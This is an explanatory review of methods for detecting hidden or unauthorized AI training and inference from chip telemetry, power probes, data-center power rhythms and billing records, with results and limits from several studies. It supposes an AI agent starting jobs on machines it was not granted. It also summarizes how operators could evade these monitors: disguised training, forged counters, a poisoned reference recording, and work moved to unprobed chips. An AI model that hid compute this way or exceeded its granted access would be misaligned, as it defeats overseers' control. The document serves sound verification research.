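# Detecting unauthorized large-scale AI workloads through power, telemetry and usage records

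## What counts as an unauthorized workload, and who could see it

An unauthorized AI workload is a computing job, or set of jobs, that trains or runs AI models without permission. Detecting one means inferring it from electricity use, heat, network traffic, chip readings and usage records. The largest AI workloads occupy thousands of specialized chips for months, so they leave physical and financial traces that outsiders can measure. Cloud companies look for these traces to stop fraud and breaches of contract. Governments may want to use them to check whether a developer has trained a powerful model without reporting it.

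The word "unauthorized" covers situations with little in common technically. A detector that works well in one can be useless in another, because the party that is lying and the instruments that can be trusted differ from case to case.

### Four cases

Suppose a company trains a model in its own data center and hides it from the regulator, despite a legal duty to report it. The company controls all the software on its machines, including the software that reads the chips' built-in sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that such a company could report values that no sensor measured, or replay values recorded during permitted work. The regulator can safely rely only on instruments outside the company's control, such as its own current probe on a chip's power cable or the electric utility's meter.

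Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, assume that protected hardware prevents the operator from altering the readings or feeding false ones to the monitor, and they state that their results depend on this assumption. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, does not assume this and looks for timing and memory behavior that still tracks real computing when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

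A customer who deceives a cloud company, or compute provider, by renting chips for one declared purpose and using them for another is in a weaker position. The customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a physical machine among customers. It therefore cannot forge the provider's readings. It can change the readings by altering how its programs run, though this slows the work. Splitting a training run among several providers is harder to catch, since each provider sees only a part.

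Outsiders steal computing power too. In cryptojacking, they mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computers. In LLMjacking, they use stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. The thief deceives the owner or account holder, and often the provider, which sees a valid login from a paying customer. If the thief has only an account, the provider's usage records are still reliable and the extra use appears on the victim's bill. If the thief controls a whole machine, nothing that machine reports can be trusted, so the evidence has to come from the network, the power supply or a hypervisor that the thief has not reached.

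In the newest case, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other programs, starts jobs on machines its operator did not grant it. There may be no human wrongdoer, and neither the operator nor the owners of those machines know about the jobs. Logs remain useful if they are stored on systems where the agent has no permission to write. An identity check may not help much, because the agent may be using its operator's valid account.

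### What the machines are doing

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. Engineers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights.

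A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some data and produces a prediction. The backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error, and the optimizer update then adjusts the weights. Inference consists of forward passes only. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as many FLOP as a forward pass over it. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload cannot remove, since the extra arithmetic uses extra energy. However, the ratio holds for equal amounts of text, and an outside observer who measures power does not know how much text the chip has processed. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a busy inference service from training by its total energy use alone.

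Scale makes a large run conspicuous. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds on accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a plausible rate for a data-center chip of the early 2020s. The run would take about 290 days on ten thousand of these chips, or a little over three months on thirty thousand.

### From the chip to the bill

Observers can monitor a workload at several distances from the chips that run it, using telemetry or side channels. Telemetry is data that hardware or software reports about itself. A side channel is a physical trace of the computation, such as supply current, that someone can measure from outside the chip.

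- The chip gives the finest detail. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second: processor and memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in each direction over the link to the host. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one GPU and sampled its current ten million times a second.
- The host is the computer that holds the accelerators. Its operating system and job scheduler can record which account started which program, and when.
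- Network equipment shows how much data machines exchange with one another and with the internet. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expect the largest training runs to produce regular patterns between machines and little outside traffic.
- A building's meters show the combined load of everything inside. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a few standard meters might cover a whole data center. But cooling and other equipment draw on the same supply, and subtracting their share adds error.
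- The utility knows how much energy a site receives. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the training of BLOOM, an open language model, at about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which averages 150 kilowatts. Climate simulation or financial modeling can also draw steady power, and Ansari knew of no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power alone.
- The bill records what hardware a customer rented and for how long. That sets an upper limit on the computing the customer could have done. Heim and colleagues judge these records very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter.

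Measurements taken farther from the chip give less detail about the workload. A regulator dealing with a dishonest operator can generally trust them more, though, because the operator owns the chips and the building's meters but usually not the utility's. Billing records, which don't fit this pattern, are excellent evidence about a cloud customer but of little use if the provider is the suspect or if the company trains on its own machines and bills no one.

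The list does not include code, training data or settings. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot inspect or keep these, by design. Any conclusion about what a customer is doing must therefore rest on what can be observed from outside the workload.

### From a kind of work to a violation

Workload classification uses such readings to infer the kind of work being done, and outputs a label such as "training", "inference" or "scientific simulation". No such classifier can output "unauthorized", because a chip's power draw doesn't depend on whether the work is permitted. Shavit (2023) similarly notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware, and differ at most in code and data.

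A detector therefore also needs a record of permitted work. For a regulator, this may be a license or a list of reported training runs. For a provider, it is the contract and whatever the customer declared. For the owner of a machine or an agent, it is the list of permitted users and jobs. The detector raises an alarm when the work it infers doesn't match this record.

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could verify a customer's identity, collect a declaration of what the rented hardware is for, automatically classify the actual workload, and follow up when the classification is uncertain or doesn't match the declaration. Baker and colleagues also base their larger scheme, which is designed for states, on declarations. A "Verifier" checks that the declarations about computing use are accurate and that the declared uses comply with the rules. It also checks that there are no large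 undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

This arrangement can fail even when the classifier identifies the workload correctly. If a customer switches from inference to training and forgets to update a form, the correct classification will trigger a pointless investigation. A thief who runs language models on the account of a company that also runs them may not trigger one at all. Some violations can be detected without a sensor. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who openly declares a deployment and hopes that nobody notices the missing approval.

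### Counting the errors

The base rate is the share of all workloads that are unauthorized. The detection rate, often called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of unauthorized workloads that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted workloads that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Imagine a provider with 10,000 workloads, 100 of them unauthorized, and a detector that errs 5% of the time on each group:

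| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unauthorized | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

With a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, only 95 of 590 alarms are correct, a precision of about 16%. About five in six alarms concern customers who did nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because of the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

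A precision figure measured in a laboratory applies to a data center only if training makes up the same share of workloads there. For undisguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% for training, a false-positive rate of 3.06% and a precision of 97.4%. Training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs they recorded. If only one workload in a hundred were training, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 25%.

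### How the proposals developed

Shavit made the first detailed proposal for monitoring large training runs. Under it, firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, which inspectors could check against the snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. The scheme assumes a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors can therefore check a random sample of chips, because a good chance of discovery is enough to deter such an adversary. The plan's weak point was that many of the chips already sold lacked the security features it required.

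US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari sees the order as proof that such reporting is administratively possible, but notes that it relied on developers' own figures. The European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, also relies on self-reported figures. As of April 2026, Ansari found no independent technical check on reported computing in the EU, the US or the UK.

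Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compute providers fill this gap by keeping records, verifying customers' claims and, in some cases, cutting off access. They argued mainly that this would be convenient for providers. Six providers they interviewed said that companies like theirs often already collect the relevant machine and network data to run their services well.

Later work turned to operators and states that might cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how chips could produce trustworthy reports of the computing used and of a cluster's layout and location. Baker and colleagues combine technical and human sources into six layers: security features on the chip, taps on the network, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer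 could in principle expose a violation without the others. Baker and colleagues concede that a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

### Where the line between training and inference stops helping

Most of these proposals focus on training because training a leading model takes a great deal of computing in one effort, and few organizations can afford it. This focus is much less useful once the model exists. Shavit acknowledged from the start that people can copy a finished model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs, which his scheme does not cover.

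The law has the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing thresholds for training compute and finds that none imposes an obligation on inference. The paper still considers these thresholds a useful first screen for models that may be highly capable.

More computing at the time of use can also make a model more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a legal threshold might, with enough inference, match models above it, but notes that many of the techniques then available stopped improving results beyond a certain point. As a possible fix, the paper considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. That would bring more models under the rule, but training would still be the trigger.

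Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier to detect whether a GPU is training a model, so even when it works correctly, it would not flag a thief or an unsupervised agent running a finished model. Such work may also be too small to detect by its scale. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that a small deployment of a leading model could fall within the measurement error of power sensors and might still be dangerous. To catch such a deployment, a monitor has to know which model is running, under whose account and on whose machine.

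## Telling training from other work at the chip

A chip's readings are good evidence of the kind of work it is doing, but they don't show whose job is running. Training is the easiest kind to recognize, because it repeats a cycle that inference doesn't contain.

### The trace of a training step

A training job repeats the forward pass, backward pass and weight update with new data each time. Some jobs run both passes on several small batches before each update. Gargiulo and Kulp trained three models of 13 to 21 billion weights this way on an NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. With two or three batches per update, each full cycle took 1.06 to 1.24 seconds.

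The forward and backward passes consist mostly of multiplying large matrices. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, so the chip draws a high and fairly even current. The backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so it takes about twice as long if the chip works at the same rate.

The current drops during the weight update because the chip's arithmetic units spend much of this time waiting for data. For each weight it is training, the chip fetches the weight and its gradient (the correction that the backward pass calculated) from memory, does a little arithmetic, and stores the new value. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update made training stand out more than any other phase did.

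Training also has a characteristic pattern of memory use. Besides the weights, the chip must hold the gradients, the optimizer's state and the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Memory use climbs as the job starts and then levels off. Rahman and Tajdari measure how much it changes in the first 30 seconds and how soon it becomes steady. The total amount in use is weak evidence of training, since a service running a large model can also fill a chip's memory.

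A single reading of a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, can also mislead. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity on an H100, an older data-center GPU, for 286 configurations that were not training, and 101 (35%) fell within the range for training. Language models reading prompts came especially close, because a model processes all the words of a prompt together, much as it does in the forward pass of training. Writing an answer is easier to tell apart from training, because the model produces one word or part of a word at a time and mostly waits for memory. A detector therefore has to follow the readings for several seconds and look for the training cycle.

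When several GPUs train one model, they have to exchange weights and gradients during each step. This produces regular bursts of traffic between the chips, which are another sign of training.

### Reading the chip's own counters

Researchers could identify AI jobs from routine readings before anyone tested whether an operator could hide those jobs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published data from 3,430 labeled jobs on a working computer cluster. Each sample held about a minute of seven GPU readings, including utilization, memory, temperature and power. They invited others to identify which of 26 neural network designs had produced each sample.

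The best method in the challenge's own trials was a random forest, a set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote. It identified the correct network design for 93% of samples from the middle of a job and 82% of samples from the first minute, perhaps because loading data looks much the same whatever the network. All the labeled jobs were AI training, so the challenge did not test whether the readings could separate training from inference. It also did not test detection when users try to hide their workloads.

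Rahman and Tajdari studied both questions. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs covered training and serving AI models, scientific simulation, rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They read the nine counters once a second and calculated 166 quantities, such as the average power draw and how regularly it repeated, for each stretch of up to a minute.

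Their design for actual use has two random forests. The first classifies work as AI or non-AI, and the second classifies AI work as training or not. The second forest uses only the shape and rhythm of power and memory use over time, not the absolute levels. This lets it work on chips of different sizes and keeps it from classifying a busy inference service as training merely because the service uses a lot of energy.

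Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labeled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, with the 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-positive rate given earlier. Five-second windows did almost as well. They present these figures as a baseline without disguises. However, the figures come from 1,396 runs, which is nearly the whole collection. Since 421 runs in the collection were disguised, the figures seem to cover both open and hidden training.

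When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work, whichever model they left out. When they trained it on a single consumer GPU and tested it on a data-center chip, accuracy was often below 50%. A regulator would need recordings from a range of data-center chips, but perhaps not from every model on the market.

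### How well disguises worked against the counters

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised disguises to defeat the current classifier and retrained it on the results. They ended with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier's training data included examples of a family, it detected that family every time.

A regulator can't expect to have examples of every disguise, so the more useful test leaves each family of disguises out of the training data in turn and measures detection on that family alone. Detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that used no inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20.

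These averages overstate how well a regulator would do, because an operator trying to avoid detection would pick the disguise that works best. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. One simple disguise from the first round, which needed no inside knowledge, was detected 59% of the time.

In the last round, the attackers could study the previous classifier's internal workings, and they escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected 87% of one unfamiliar family of disguises from that round and 43% of the other. The second family used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Because LoRA updates fewer weights, it produces a weaker signal.

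Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, which they call a disaster scenario. The result suggests that a regulator would have to keep its current classifier secret and replace it regularly. They leave open whether retraining would make such attacks less effective in general, or whether anyone who obtained the latest version could always find a way past it.

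Readings from outside the chip would help. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop computer's GPU with the reading from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads. In ordinary work, the plug reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, which kept its main processor busy. The plug measured this extra load, which the GPU's counters did not register.

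### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one H200. They did not use the chip's counters. The coil doesn't respond to steady current, so they could not measure how much energy the chip used and had to identify the work from fluctuations in the current.

Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The models had 4 to 21 billion weights and ran inference and three types of training. A two-stage random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy for models absent from its own training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate.

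The equipment can be slower than what Gargiulo and Kulp used, because almost all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second. When they cut the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original, accuracy fell only to about 95%.

They made another 680 recordings of training under four disguises and again tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. The table gives their 95% intervals across the 17 models.

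| Disguise | Trained without disguises | Trained on the other three |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 74–92% | 100% |
| Third | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Fourth, based on LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA was again the hardest to detect. The update took up only about 1% of each recording, so it barely affected quantities that the classifier calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It compares the lowest point of the current, averaged over 20 milliseconds, with the typical level in the same recording:

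dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

A steady current gives a value near zero. The disguised LoRA recordings had a typical value of 0.68, meaning the fluctuating current fell to about a third of its usual level. If the dip is deep enough and consists mainly of slow fluctuations, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The requirement for slow fluctuations prevents a brief idle period from counting as an update.

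With this rule, the detection rate for the fourth disguise rose to between 98% and 100%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch that disguise, so the result doesn't show that it would catch a new disguise. They also chose the threshold so that the rule raised no additional false alarms on their recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested the rule on others, it raised a few additional false alarms.

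Gargiulo and Kulp report that the disguises cut training throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by 28% to 69% compared with openly training all of the model's weights. An operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time to process the same text. That would be a heavy burden for a run that already takes months on thousands of chips, though it might not deter someone making a small change to an existing model. Disguised LoRA lost the most throughput, and it also limits what the training can change.

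It is hard to tell from these results whether the probe is better than the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%, but Gargiulo and Kulp compare their own results with 98.2%, which was the accuracy for the whole collection. The two studies also used different disguises, so the rates don't measure the same thing.

### Comparing the chip with its declared work

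Both of these classifiers need examples of training workloads, preferably including the disguises an operator might use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector trained only on permitted work. The regulator records the chip's current while the chip runs the workloads the operator has declared, and later looks for readings that don't match those recordings.

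Kimpson used one H200 and a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The 23.4 hours of recordings also included open training, hidden training and non-AI work, which Kimpson kept for testing.

The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random until each item stands alone. An unusual item takes fewer splits to separate, so it receives a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of declared work, at the score that 95% of their five-second windows stayed below. In continuous use, a new window began every second, and an alarm started only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

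On the test day, Kimpson's recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor ran during less than half an hour of declared inference and raised no alarms in that time, but this result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour. That uncertainty is too large for a provider with thousands of busy chips to plan around.

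For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on the same GPU with examples of both declared work and training. It also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during the declared inference. Kimpson then trained two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on their published recordings and tested them on his own recordings. The version trained without disguises missed every window of one hidden run. The version trained with them caught that run but labeled all of the declared prompt reading as training.

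A regulator could not have foreseen this mistake from the published data. It is surprising because Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of inference were all similar to prompt reading. Their models were at least 20 times larger than Kimpson's, which may partly explain it. Kimpson's reconstruction was also somewhat less accurate than the original on the original recordings, so the test doesn't settle which method is better.

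The two methods also detect different things. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which could be training, a physics simulation or a new type of inference that the operator forgot to report. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. It also raised the alarm for a training run that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate before deciding whether anyone has broken the rules.

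### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on its reference recordings, which define what is normal. If these recordings leave out a type of declared work, one of two things can happen.

If the regulator records the chip only while it generates answers, the monitor treats idling as abnormal. In this case, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the false alarms make the fault obvious.

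A partial omission is more dangerous because a regulator who sees only that there are no alarms would assume that the monitor is working. Kimpson trained the detector only on answer-writing but included idle periods in the separate recordings that set the threshold. Their high scores raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then raised no alarms during declared answer-writing or idle time, but it also missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

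A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training a model while the regulator makes the recordings. Because the threshold is set at the 95th percentile, training that makes up just over 5% of the recordings will raise it into the range of scores that training produces. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to 340 windows of declared work (about half an hour) was enough to make the monitor miss one hidden run completely.

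The regulator can check the monitor by running known training on the chip. This test would expose the partial omission, because the faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while a working one flagged all of them. It would not expose the small amount of training in the reference, because in that case the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run.

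This happens because ordinary training looks very different from declared inference, so its score stays above even a raised threshold. Mixing training with inference brings the score closer to that of the declared work. A useful test workload would have to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training does, so the regulator still has to anticipate disguises, although it no longer needs examples of them to train the detector.

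Supervising the recording is the better protection. Kimpson recommends that the regulator make sure the operator cannot train during the recording and spread the recordings over several sessions. A reference taken from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same declared inference on other days. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template similarly have to establish first that the template is genuine.

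### Who has to be trusted

The three studies rely on different parties and equipment:

| Study | Source of the readings | What the regulator has to trust | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters | The counters, the connection and the monitoring software | Probably training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on the power cable | The probe, and examples from other workloads | Probably training |
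| Kimpson | A probe on the power cable | The probe, and a reference made on the operator's chip | Undeclared work |

A cloud provider can already use the counters to monitor its customers, who can't forge the readings. The probes are for a regulator who doesn't trust the hardware's owner, and using them requires access to the machines and a way to prevent tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site.

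A probe also covers only the cable it surrounds. In Kimpson's setup, it missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board. None of these studies tested one probe on several GPUs, so a data center with ten thousand chips might need ten thousand probes. Monitoring a random sample of chips would be cheaper, and Shavit's 2023 proposal relied on sampling, but an operator can see which chips have probes and put its hidden work on the others. Sampling counter readings would avoid this problem if the counters were reliable and the operator couldn't tell which readings the regulator was going to check.

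### Making the counters trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections a regulator would need before trusting an operator's counters. The first is that the monitor must get the readings by a route the operator's software can't alter.

The readings also need a digital signature, made with a secret key inside the chip. The signature shows which chip sent the readings and that nobody has changed them since. To stop an operator from resending old readings, the regulator can include a fresh random number in each request and require the chip to sign that number together with its answer.

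Secure boot makes the machine check the monitoring software before running it. Otherwise the operator could substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference, and its false results would carry a valid signature.

Signing a reading doesn't make it accurate, and O'Gara and colleagues stress that a secure component's results are untrustworthy if someone has corrupted its input data. They also point out that current AI chips have performance counters to help programmers find errors and improve speed, but users can reset them. They suggest "secure meters" that count operations and data transfers and that users can't reset. The meters would have to keep their totals when power is lost, perhaps with a capacitor that supplies enough energy to save them.

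The operator may also attack the chip physically. O'Gara and colleagues note that the secure areas on existing chips weren't designed to withstand an untrusted owner with unsupervised access. They discuss enclosures that detect an intrusion and erase the chip's keys. But much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and an enclosure for an AI chip must let out hundreds of watts of heat.

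### What chip makers offer in 2026

NVIDIA now sells chips with some of this technology and runs a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest reported the service's general release in May 2026. A program on the host computer sends power, temperature, utilization and other readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. Fleet Intelligence is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs.

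The service also offers attestation, in which a chip provides signed evidence of its identity and condition. NVIDIA checks this evidence, daily or on request, against the values it expects for genuine, unaltered firmware. NVIDIA says that the private signing key on its Blackwell chips is fixed in the hardware at manufacture, and that neither the firmware nor the host can read it.

NVIDIA's description of Fleet Intelligence mentions signatures on evidence about the chip and its configuration, but not on power and utilization readings. An operator who controls the host might therefore be able to send false readings from a chip that passes every integrity check. NVIDIA has published the program's source code, which lets customers see what data it collects but doesn't prove a particular machine is running an unmodified copy.

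When NVIDIA first announced the service, it described it as optional and installed by customers themselves, and said that NVIDIA GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service wasn't designed for regulation, and a regulator could depend on it only if a law or contract required operators to use it. Attestation through Fleet Intelligence also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100 and H200.

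Another service, from Intel, can check NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs together with the protected virtual machine that uses them (Intel, 2026), so a regulator would not have to rely on NVIDIA alone to evaluate the evidence. But this service also checks the condition of the equipment, not its workload.

NVIDIA is extending attestation from single chips to larger systems. Its Vera Rubin platform applies confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, to a full rack of 72 GPUs. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, an NVIDIA talk covered attestation in Fleet Intelligence and "out-of-band" attestation, which generally means checking a device through a separate management channel. Such a channel could eventually help protect the readings from the host, but the talk is not evidence that anyone can use it for this yet.

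Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues doubt that confidential computing would be enough against a well-funded operator. Researchers have broken several such systems, and NVIDIA's version isn't meant to resist advanced physical attacks. Their paper, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, instead proposes giving the GPU new calculations at intervals and timing its answers. Some calculations occupy the units that AI models use for matrix multiplication, and others check whether data is in the GPU's own memory. If the chip is busy with something else, its answers should arrive late.

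These calculations take computing power and energy away from the owner's own work. A late answer indicates that the chip is busy but doesn't identify the job. Monfared and colleagues present the tests as rough indicators of use, not proof.

### From one GPU to a cluster

The largest systems in these experiments had eight GPUs in a single machine. A leading model trains on thousands of chips in many machines, which exchange data over a different type of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect such training to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication between chips. They have some evidence for this, since their classifier detected at least 99.6% of training under each of the four disguises that used several GPUs, even when that disguise was left out of its training data. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud in which inference drew less power than training, but nobody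 in that data was trying to evade detection.

The experiments also left out much of the work that real data centers do. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, and Gargiulo and Kulp ran language models without having them generate answers. Kimpson's declared work came from one small model. An operator that serves dozens of models under changing demand would have a much longer declaration, and nobody knows how quickly the overhead of recording it would grow.

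None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. In this form of training, a language model typically generates many answers and receives a score for them before each weight update, so a five-second window might contain only inference even though the job is training. Developers now use this method widely, so it matters whether a detector would have to watch for minutes instead of seconds.

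All three teams tested their detectors against disguises they had designed themselves. Rahman and Tajdari worked with standard AI software and did not test attackers who write their own low-level GPU programs. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the LoRA disguise that had caused the most trouble in the earlier studies. An independent team with an incentive to evade detection might find better disguises.

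The results also cover only NVIDIA hardware, and the two probe studies used a single GPU model. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon chips as still to be tested. These chips have their own counters, but a regulator would need new recordings from each type to estimate how often a detector would be wrong.

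## Reading the power of a whole data center

One meter on a building's power supply could replace thousands of chip-level probes, although it records much less detail. A large training run still stands out because its chips' power draw rises and falls in unison.

### Why training makes a building pulse

When thousands of chips train one model, each works on a different share of the data, and they must combine their results before any can start the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues) divides this cycle into a computing phase, when the chips draw a lot of power, and a communication phase, when they draw much less. Because every chip waits for the slowest one, the whole cluster moves through these phases together.

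*EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of rack power supply, estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and only 7 megawatts while communicating. The drop is smaller if the software runs some of the communication during computation.

The servers in a service that answers users' questions don't share a cycle. Each server adds new requests to its batch and removes finished ones at every step, so its rhythm keeps changing. The servers also don't wait for one another, so when one draws more power, another is probably drawing less.

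Suppose each chip's power typically varies by 100 watts around its average. If N chips vary in step, their total varies by N × 100 watts. If they vary independently, the variations partly cancel out. The squares of the variations then add up, so the total varies by √(N × 100²) = √N × 100 watts.

| Chips | Variation in step | Independent variation | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 W | 100 W | 1 |
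| 100 | 10 kW | 1 kW | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 MW | 10 kW | 100 |

If the 10,000 chips draw 1,000 watts each on average, the building's load varies by 10% when they work in step and by 0.1% when they don't. The largest training runs should therefore be the easiest to detect.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this cycle to study how data centers disturb the electricity grid. In simplified form, the power at time t is

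P(t) = P_c × (1 − d × c(t) + noise)

Here P_c is the typical power during computing, and c(t) is 0 while the chips compute and 1 while they communicate. The drop, d, averages 0.3, so a run that draws 100 megawatts while computing draws about 70 while communicating. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, depending on the run, and computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle.

Ko and Zhu took these values from published studies, including reports that linked AI data centers to grid oscillations near 1 hertz. Companies keep measurements of whole facilities private, so Ko and Zhu could only roughly compare their model with public power traces. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and at Meta told them that the model matched what the researchers had seen in their own work.

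### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm, tested only on simulated power traces. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model and inference with their own model, which they have not checked against measurements. Their detection rates therefore apply to real data centers only as far as those data centers behave like the models.

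The rhythm of a real run drifts, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. A test for a single fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated training when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues' detector follows the frequency as it moves:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice it calculates a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It uses 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
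2. It compares the strength at each frequency with the median for that slice and takes the logarithm of the ratio. This contrast is high where one frequency stands out, and it stays the same if the whole building's load rises.
3. It picks one frequency in each slice to form the path with the highest score, where score = (sum of the contrasts − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of slices.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

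The penalty for moving lets the path follow a gradual drift but discourages jumps between unrelated random peaks. The Viterbi algorithm quickly finds the best of the 23^36 possible paths by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each slice. Engineers developed this kind of tracking for sonar, and physicists also use it to search for gravitational waves.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run would exceed it. In those windows, the AI load was 90% inference and 10% small training and fine-tuning jobs. At that threshold, the detector caught at least 96% of windows in which an undisguised training run replaced the inference. It caught all of them when the frequency varied by 0.4 hertz or less.

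The simulation treated inference as one huge service, which made training harder to detect than it would be at a real site, where the fluctuations of many separate servers would cancel out. But it also gave inference no regular rhythm, which made it easier to tell from training.

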